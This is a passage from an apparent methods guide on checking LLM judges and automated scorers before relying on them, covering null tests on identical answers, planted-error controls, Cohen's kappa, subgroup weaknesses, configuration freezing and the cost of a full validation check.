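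The ranking formats also differed. The original benchmark forced the models to choose an order, which may have produced part of the reversal. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties, and the models tied every set of identical applications, whether the names suggested different races or the applicants just had different hobbies, so the ranking results had to come from applications of varying quality. When Vohra and Ravikiran reran the original charity materials, both effects went in the published directions, but neither differed clearly from zero. The reversal may be real for those materials or due to chance.

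Their own study nearly produced a false finding too. When they reworded the instructions on a subset of applications, Black applicants appeared to lose 0.32 points. But the Black and white names in that subset were attached to different applications, and those with Black names had already scored lower under the original wording. When the same applications were scored with both Black and white names, the difference was 0.01. Listing a candidate first improved the candidate's rank by 0.11 positions, at least as much as any demographic effect they measured.

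### Errors that agree with expectations

Kirouane and Petrocheilos report that each of their false claims "agreed with what we expected, which is why it survived review". For example, their model scored 17.5 points lower on Greek questions than on English ones, which fits the common belief that models think better in English. But the English questions were easier, and the difference was only 1.4 points when the researchers used the same questions and changed only the language of the reasoning. The Qwen model lost 6.6 points in commonsense compared with its own original model, but they had credited it with a large gain because they compared it with another company's original model.

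This is one team's account of its own mistakes, but simple arithmetic suggests that the problem is wider. Suppose researchers get 800 results they expected and 200 that surprise them, and 10% of each group are artifacts of the scoring tool. They check 80% of the surprising results and 10% of the expected ones, and every check catches any artifact. Of the 100 artifacts, 76 go undetected, and 72 of those are among the expected results. Surprising results probably contain a higher proportion of artifacts, but even if that proportion were 40%, only 16 would go undetected, far fewer than 72.

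Lists of famous artifacts, including the cases above, therefore can't show how common artifacts are, because they come mostly from results that somebody had a reason to doubt. Some results are checked for reasons other than surprise. The GPT-4 paper confirmed what many users believed, but it drew a critique because it spread so widely and its authors had made the experiment easy to repeat. In the search-agent study described earlier, Pagadala and colleagues read the rejected answers even though the scores supported their hypothesis.

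Researchers can protect themselves by choosing their checks before they see the result. Kirouane and Petrocheilos did this in a later round of training meant to fix the missing answer lines. They set their thresholds in advance and trained a control model on random rewards. Missing lines fell from 24.1% to 2.5%, compared with 22.1% for the control. Accuracy rose by 3.5 points, but they did not claim this as an improvement because it was smaller than the 7.7-point range between seeds.

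### Testing whether the tool is at fault

A developer whose model scores badly has a reason to look for grading faults. Almost any benchmark contains some, but finding one doesn't show that it caused the result. For example, some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible, but that doesn't explain why a model failed the puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved.

The most direct way to test whether the scorer produced an effect is to run a different scorer on the same outputs, as Hasan and Lwowski did with fallback rules. If the effect disappears, and the new scorer could have detected a real one, the original scoring produced it. If the effect remains, the outputs are more likely to be the cause. This test settled the GPT-4 coding result, where the score for the same replies rose from 10% to 70% once the extra text was removed.

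Rescoring saved replies can also rule out the scorer as the cause of a discrepancy, as it did with Kirouane and Petrocheilos's sixth fault. A model had left out the requested answer line in 24% of its replies, but when they reran it, the figure was 1.1%. They suspected the scorer, so they ran its current version on the saved replies.

| Replies | Scorer | Missing answer lines |
|---|---|---|
| Saved | Original | 24% |
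| Saved | Current | 24.1% |
| New | Current | 1.1% |

The scorer was working, so the replies had to be different. A default setting had switched off the model's reasoning, and the new files were mislabeled. After the researchers corrected the setting, the model reproduced all 5,156 saved replies exactly.

Rescoring can't test the effect of anything set before the model answers, such as the prompt, the questions, the length limit or the agent software. To test those, evaluators have to generate new outputs, changing one feature at a time without changing what the task tests. For example, asking for a short program that prints the Tower of Hanoi moves would avoid the length problem, but it would test whether a model knows the method rather than whether it can carry it out.

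A new tool can also miss a real effect because it isn't sensitive enough, as when a judge gives every answer a 10. Before treating a vanished effect as an artifact, evaluators need to show that the new tool can detect a difference of the disputed size. Vohra and Ravikiran's test with planted disparities showed this for large differences but not for ones as small as those in the original study. Those small differences could still be either real or artifacts of the original tool.

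## Checking a scoring tool before relying on it

Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of a known size to learn whether their method could have found a real one. Evaluators can run the same kind of test before they score anything. The seven-step procedure below puts the cheap tests early, so that evaluators don't pay for human labels to check a judge that has already failed.

| Step | Faults it can catch | Faults it can miss |
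|---|---|---|
| Define the property | A scoring rule that measures something else | A judge that ignores a good rule |
| Run null tests | Differences that the tool invents | A tool that never finds any difference |
| Run positive controls | A tool too blunt for the differences that matter | Kinds of fault that nobody planted |
| Compare with human labels | Leniency, strictness and biases that people don't share | Errors that people make too |
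| Check subgroups | Weak spots behind a good average | Groups that nobody thought to separate |
| Read failures and successes | Extraction errors, wrong keys, undeserved passes | Small shifts in the average |
| Freeze and log the configuration | Changes between the check and the real study | Faults present from the start |

### Defining the property

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to define precisely what they want to measure, state what the definition excludes and measure its components separately. The exclusions matter because a judge may otherwise penalize the wrong thing, as the summarization judge did when it marked omissions as hallucinations. A better definition of hallucination might read "a claim that the source does not support; leaving something out does not count". The judge and the human labelers would then follow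 the same rule, and evaluators could test the judge on a short but accurate summary, which should get full marks.

The definition should also state which errors are worse. The Network's guide gives the example of a hiring tool, which one company might use to avoid missing strong candidates and another to filter out unqualified ones. A judge that suits the first company may be useless to the second.

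### Identical answers, and the judge that always ties

A null test runs a scoring tool on material that contains nothing for it to detect. A deception classifier is tested on honest replies, and an agent benchmark on an agent that does nothing. The simplest null test for a pairwise judge is to have it compare two copies of the same answer.

*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) combined this test with a positive control, a test on material with a known difference. The study used 102 prompts from RewardBench 2, a public benchmark for judges that supplies a better and a worse answer to each prompt. Two judges compared the better answer with a copy of itself, and also with the worse answer, which was about equally long. The neutral instruction was to pick the better answer or declare a tie if the two were about equal. The strict instruction was to pick a winner only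 if it had a material advantage.

| Judge | Instruction | Preferences among 102 identical pairs | Picked the better answer | Tied | Picked the worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Neutral | 0 | 82% | 0% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Strict | 0 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Neutral | 0 | 87% | 1% | 11% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Strict | 0 | 79% | 7% | 14% |

All four rows show perfect scores on the null test. A judge that always answered "tie" would also score perfectly, because "tie" is the correct verdict on every identical pair. Only the positive control would show that such a judge never picks the better answer. The strict instruction moved Qwen2.5 partway toward always answering "tie".

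For Qwen2.5, the strict instruction added ties but halved the number of wrong choices, so it is the better option for anyone who thinks a tie is less than about a quarter as bad as a wrong choice. For Qwen3.6, it produced more ties and more wrong choices, so there is no reason to use it on these questions.

A clean result on a small test also leaves room for a real fault. If a judge shows no false preference in *n* pairs, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is

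$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a judge never prefers one copy over the other in 102 pairs, the upper limit on its preference rate is 2.9%. Usami and colleagues ran two more judges on the same prompts and required this limit to be below 5%. Under the neutral instruction, one of these judges, gpt-oss-120b, preferred one copy over the other twice. That is a rate of 2%, but the upper limit is 6%, so the judge did not meet the requirement. It might well have met it in a larger test.

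A test on identical answers can miss position bias. In a smaller experiment, Llama-3.1-8B rated all 40 pairs of identical text as ties. On 60 pairs of answers that met the same requirements in different words, it never returned a tie, and in 58 of those pairs it chose the same position in both orders.

Equivalent answers are therefore the better null test, but someone has to establish that they are equivalent. Usami and colleagues did this for 96 small programming tasks by running each program on every input the task allowed. Three newer judges rated the two programs equal in all 96 equivalent pairs. No such proof exists for ordinary prose, so a person has to read each pair.

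Results from different kinds of null material should be kept separate. Llama-3.1-8B picked a winner in all 80 comparisons of two blank answers. Pooling these with the 40 comparisons of real text that it called ties gives a false-preference rate of 67%, which would make a problem with blank inputs look like a general one.

### Known differences and planted errors

A positive control should include differences as small as the ones researchers hope to find, because a judge that detects large differences can miss small ones. Usami and colleagues wrote answers that met between zero and five of a task's requirements. When one answer met five more requirements than the other, all three judges in that experiment picked it every time. When the gap was a single requirement, Llama-3.1-8B picked the better answer 61% of the time and Qwen2.5-32B did so 94% of the time, though Qwen2.5-32B fell to 50% under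 the strict instruction. The minimum detectable difference from an earlier section can help set the size of the smallest differences in the control.

Questions with known answers can be used to check whether a scoring tool rates right answers higher than wrong ones. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, judges separated right answers from wrong ones about twice as well when they also received the correct answer. They gave 97.5% of the right answers a 4 or a 5 out of 5 with it, but only 73.3% without it. The study's statistical model still passed its standard diagnostics, because those check whether the calculation has settled on stable estimates, not whether the ratings follow correctness.

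A control is informative only if it runs with the same prompt and information as the real scoring. The study used the well-separated ratings to set the ends of its quality scale, but its judges rated the experimental answers without the correct answer, so the weaker separation describes the tool as the study used it.

Evaluators can check a tool that scores long pieces of work by planting errors in a good example. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, Alexander (2026) took a data science project that had scored well and made seven copies, each with one fault. Seven models graded every version three times.

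| Version of the project | Average grade |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 95% |
| A reference to a table that doesn't exist | 95% |
| The wrong data source named | 93% |
| A causal claim from a model that shows only an association | 93% |
| A false main finding | 92% |
| Tests that check nothing | 92% |
| An adjustment that the paper describes but the model leaves out | 90% |
| Invented data that the paper describes as downloaded | 14% |

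Only the invented data changed the grade much. Under the rubric, any project that relies on simulated data gets zero, and six of the seven graders applied that rule. The seventh, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave all eight versions 100%. The other faults lowered the grade by at most five points on average, although GPT-6 Sol took off 15 for the missing adjustment. A three-point drop for a false main finding, averaged over 21 gradings, is probably real. Someone with a single grade couldn't detect a drop that small, because a grader's three scores for the same project typically differed by almost four points.

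The graders may have detected the faults even though the scores dropped only slightly. The rubric divides 108 points among 26 items, so a grader could detect a false finding and still deduct only a few points. The written comments would show whether the grader missed the fault or the rubric assigns few points to it, and these problems need different fixes. It helps to decide how many points should be deducted for each planted fault before looking at the grades.

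### What 90% agreement is worth

A tool that passes both kinds of control is ready for comparison with human labels. Raw agreement, the share of outputs on which the judge and a person give the same verdict, is easy to understand but can be very misleading. Suppose both call 85% of outputs good. Even if they gave their verdicts at random in those proportions, they would agree on 0.85² + 0.15², or 74.5%, of outputs. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement they cover:

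$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If the two agree on 90% of outputs, kappa is (0.90 − 0.745) / 0.255, or about 0.61. The next table keeps raw agreement at 90% and changes only how common good outputs are.

| Share that each rater calls good | Agreement by chance | Kappa | Bad outputs that the judge catches, per 100 outputs |
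|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.80 | 45 of 50 |
| 85% | 74.5% | 0.61 | 10 of 15 |
| 95% | 90.5% | −0.05 | 0 of 5 |

In the last row, the judge agrees with the person 90% of the time and misses every bad output.

Kappa can also mislead when the correct verdict is always the same. RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one, and the usual code for loading it always puts the preferred answer first. A judge that is right 95% of the time therefore picks the first answer 95% of the time, so chance agreement is also 95% and kappa is zero. *Reliability without Validity* reports that randomizing the order gave its judges kappas between 0.62 and 0.90. An evaluator should publish the full table of verdicts alongside kappa, since the table also gives the sensitivity and specificity needed to correct a measured rate.

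That study, by Norman, Rivera and Hughes, compared 21 judges from nine providers across about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, where experts had chosen between two answers or declared a tie, every judge's kappa was about 34 to 41 points below its raw agreement. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.51, with a raw agreement of 84.9%.

Chance agreement, the paper's explanation for this gap, can't account for all of it. With three equally common verdicts, chance agreement is one third, and 84.9% would give a kappa of 0.77. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties. The raw figure leaves out every pair that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. If it does, a kappa of 0.51 corresponds to a raw agreement of about 67% over all pairs, and the judges agree with people fairly well when people have a preference but are poor at recognizing pairs that people call ties. Anyone publishing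 an agreement figure should therefore state which items it covers.

The best judge also depends on the test. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but 19th or 20th on JudgeBench, which tests judges on objective correctness. (The paper's abstract gives the largest shift as 14 places, but its tables imply 15.) Kappas on MT-Bench all fell between 0.38 and 0.51, so small differences could change a judge's rank by several places. On JudgeBench they ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 scored 0.45 and 0.46 on MT-Bench, but 0.31 and 0.61 on JudgeBench. This supports UK AISI's advice to test an automatic grader on the specific task before relying on it.

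Agreement between judges doesn't show that they agree with people. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) had six judges assess how AI agents used software tools. Pairs of judges agreed on 79.1% of verdicts when they saw the correct answers and 92.6% when they didn't. The paper attributes the higher figure to judges giving the same few verdicts more often. That can't fully explain the increase, because kappa, which adjusts for this, also rose from 0.42 to 0.56. Judges that can't see the correct answers may also agree because they miss the same errors.

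A high correlation with human scores isn't enough either, because correlation doesn't measure whether a tool is stricter than people. When Alexander had the models grade 56 student projects, Claude Opus 5.5's marks had the highest correlation with those of human teaching assistants, at 0.74, but averaged 41 points lower on a 100-point scale. Gemini 3.8 Flash's marks had a correlation of 0.69 and averaged 10 points lower. Opus would be better for ranking students, and Gemini for applying the assistants' pass mark. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 of 54 judges reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with human ratings, but only 27 of those also showed human-like agreement as measured by kappa.

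### When people disagree, or when two ratings are right

Alexander's comparison can't show whether Opus was too harsh or the teaching assistants were too generous. Errors in human labels also limit how well any judge can score. In *Judge's Verdict*, 1,994 items each had three human labels, and the average kappa between two people was 0.80. If the labels are yes-or-no and both answers are equally common, two people with that kappa agree on 90% of items. If their errors are independent, each is right about 95% of the time, and a flawless judge would have a kappa of only about 0.89 against one of them. A majority of three such people would be right about 99% of the time, so extra labels make the standard more accurate. They don't correct mistakes that all three make, such as missing a false claim because its tone is confident.

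Some disagreement between raters isn't error. Two careful people may differ on whether a joke is demeaning because the instructions allow both readings. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), by Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, compares two ways of collecting ratings. In the usual method, forced choice, a person must pick one option, while in the other they mark every reasonable option, which may include both "yes" and "no". Forced choice records the same "yes" from someone who is certain and from someone who finds both answers reasonable.

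Requiring human labelers to choose a single rating for each reply can lead an evaluator to choose the worse judge. Suppose 70 of 100 replies have one defensible rating and the other 30 have two. Judge A is right on all 70 and matches the labelers' choice on half of the 30, so its agreement is 85%. Judge B is wrong on eight of the 70, but it shares the labelers' leanings and matches them on 27 of the 30, so its agreement is 89%. Judge B scores higher, although it made eight indefensible ratings and A made none. Asking labelers to mark every reasonable rating would reveal the difference, but only if they are selective, because a labeler who marks every option as reasonable can never find fault with a judge.

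Ambiguous items also make the final score less precise. If 40 of the 70 clear replies are demeaning, the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%, depending on how one reads the instructions for the other 30. No judge can narrow that range, so the evaluator has to use the definition to decide the unclear cases, or publish the range.

### Weak spots behind a good average

Usami and colleagues later tested another Qwen judge on 485 new prompts. It never preferred one of two identical answers, and it picked the better answer 86% of the time under the neutral instruction and 80% under the strict one. Both results met their requirements. But under the strict instruction, it succeeded in only 58 of 154 comparisons (38%) in the category that tests whether an answer follows precise instructions, compared with 88% in the other five categories combined. Only 77 of the 485 prompts were in the weak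 category, too few to pull the average below the threshold. Someone using this judge to compare how well chatbots follow formatting instructions would have been relying on it in its weakest category.

A scoring tool's agreement with humans can vary as much across the criteria in a rubric as across topics. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) had three LLM judges assess chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis. The majority verdict had a kappa of 0.74 against a human consensus, but by criterion, kappa ranged from 0.97 for "No Referral" to 0.34 for "Embellishes". A developer who saw only the overall figure would have far too much confidence in the "Embellishes" scores.

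The most important subgroups are usually the models under comparison, since a judge that grades one of them less accurately can reverse the result, as Fiedler found. Accuracy is also worth measuring separately for different languages, different answer lengths and refusals. With many small groups, some will look bad by chance, so a poor result in one is a reason to label more examples from that group before drawing a conclusion.

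### Reading the passes as well as the failures

People found most of the faults in earlier sections by reading the outputs. But reading only the failures tends to raise a score, as with audits of answer keys, and can make it less accurate. Suppose a model passes 700 of 1,000 tasks, and 5% of the passes (35) and 5% of the failures (15) are scored wrongly. The correct score is 680. An evaluator who reads every failure and none of the passes will find 15 mistakes and raise the score to 715, which is further from 680 than the original 700.

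A random sample of passes can be fairly small. By the formula for null tests, if 60 sampled passes contain no mistakes, at most about 5% of all passes are undeserved. With 150, the limit falls to 2%.

The reader needs the raw prompt, the complete output, the extracted answer and the verdict, and should form an opinion before looking at the verdict. For agents, this can mean reading hundreds of pages. UK AISI generates thousands of agent transcripts in its tests, and *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* (UK AISI, 2025) presents early results from analyzing them. Reading individual outputs is a poor way to detect a small shift that affects every score, such as a judge giving one model's essays an extra 0.2 points on average.

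### Freezing what passed the test

Identifying a scoring tool requires more than the judge's name. Usami and colleagues count the model version, chat template, rubric, generation settings, parser and serving software as one configuration. If any of them changes, they treat the result as a new tool that needs a new test. For one of their local models, Devstral Small 2, changing the rubric also changed how often the parser failed. The parser rejected 211 of the model's 612 verdicts because they were wrapped in code-block marks. It rejected 188 of 306 under the neutral instruction and 23 of 306 under the strict one. Removing the marks would be a sensible repair, but the repaired tool would need its own test.

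The log should also state what the judge's input contained. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, judges rated identical answers with and without other agents' comments on the question. When the comments were correct, Mistral-7B tended to give higher ratings than without them, while Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B tended to give lower ones.

Evaluators should choose a scoring prompt on one set of labeled outputs and test it on another. Suppose ten prompts each agree with people 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. On a set of 100 outputs, the best of the ten would agree with people about 90% of the time by luck. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators who refine a rubric in stages to document every change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

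Researchers can only partly freeze a judge that another company runs. The provider reports a model name, but researchers can't verify that the model or the software around it has stayed the same. As described earlier, the safeguard is to score a fixed set of outputs again before each new study.

### What evaluators do in practice

In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. About half of the papers discussed whether their benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and nearly all had a weakness in at least one area. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), the same review found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 27% chose at least some of their material because it was convenient. The reviewed papers date from 2018 to 2024, so current practice may be better. Bean and colleagues also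 provide a checklist and suggest publishing the completed checklist as an appendix, with a reason for each skipped item.

Official guidance now covers much of the procedure. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include Britain and the United States, recommends checking automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample and testing the grader for bias and calibration. It notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate validity and reproducibility. The network's guide does not cover tests of how a model tends to behave, tests of agents, or the interpretation of results, so anyone measuring how often an agent deceives its users has to adapt advice written mainly for tests of ability.

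The Network's guide builds on a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments on that draft until March 31, 2026. The Network's guide, published in July, still links to the draft. NIST has also published statistical models that often give more precise estimates of uncertainty, and illustrates them with results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. UK AISI's *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* requires contributors to fix the version of every piece of software they use, and strongly recommends an automated test that runs at least one task from start to finish.

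*Reliability without Validity* proposes a shorter list of minimum requirements for LLM judges: publishing kappa, swapping the answers' positions, repeating every verdict at least three times with caching off, using at least two benchmarks and, if the judge is very consistent, checking that it isn't also strongly biased. The last requirement addresses judges such as Qwen 3 8B, which scored 0.99 out of 1 for consistency between repeats even though the first slot's win rate was 19 percentage points away from 50%. The list doesn't require testing with planted errors or reading outputs, so a judge could meet every requirement and still miss a false main finding.

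### A reporting list and what it costs

The table below estimates the time and money needed for a full check of a pairwise judge. The time estimates assume two minutes per human label, three minutes to confirm that two answers are equivalent, ten minutes to plant an error and five minutes to read an output in full. The price of a call assumes 800 tokens at $5 per million. The token count is about the average in the 102-prompt test by Usami and colleagues, and the rate was the highest input price among the 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity* in April 2026. A judge that writes out its reasoning or reads a whole project will cost several times more.

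On these assumptions, the calls cost about $6 in total and the work takes about 50 hours, plus time for subgroups. A team that can't do all of it should still do the controls and the reading, and describe its scores as unvalidated against human labels.

| What to report | Minimum check | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Definition, exclusions and relative cost of errors | One page, with examples of unclear cases | 4 hours |
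| False preferences, with an upper limit | 100 identical pairs, and 100 equivalent pairs in both orders | 5 hours and $1.20 |
| Success on known differences, by size, with ties shown separately | 60 pairs with planted errors, in both orders | 10 hours and $0.50 |
| Consistency between repeats, and the first slot's win rate | 100 pairs in both orders, three times, with caching off | $2.40 |
| Full table of judge and human verdicts, kappa, and agreement between people | 300 random pairs, two people each | 20 hours and $1.20 |
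| The same figures for each model and main category | 50 more labeled pairs per group, two people each | 3.5 hours and $0.20 per group |
| Mistakes among failures and among successes | 60 of each, chosen at random | 10 hours |
| Complete configuration, raw outputs, unreadable replies and all changes | Saved files, and a fixed set of 200 pairs to score again after any change | 2 hours, then $0.80 per change |
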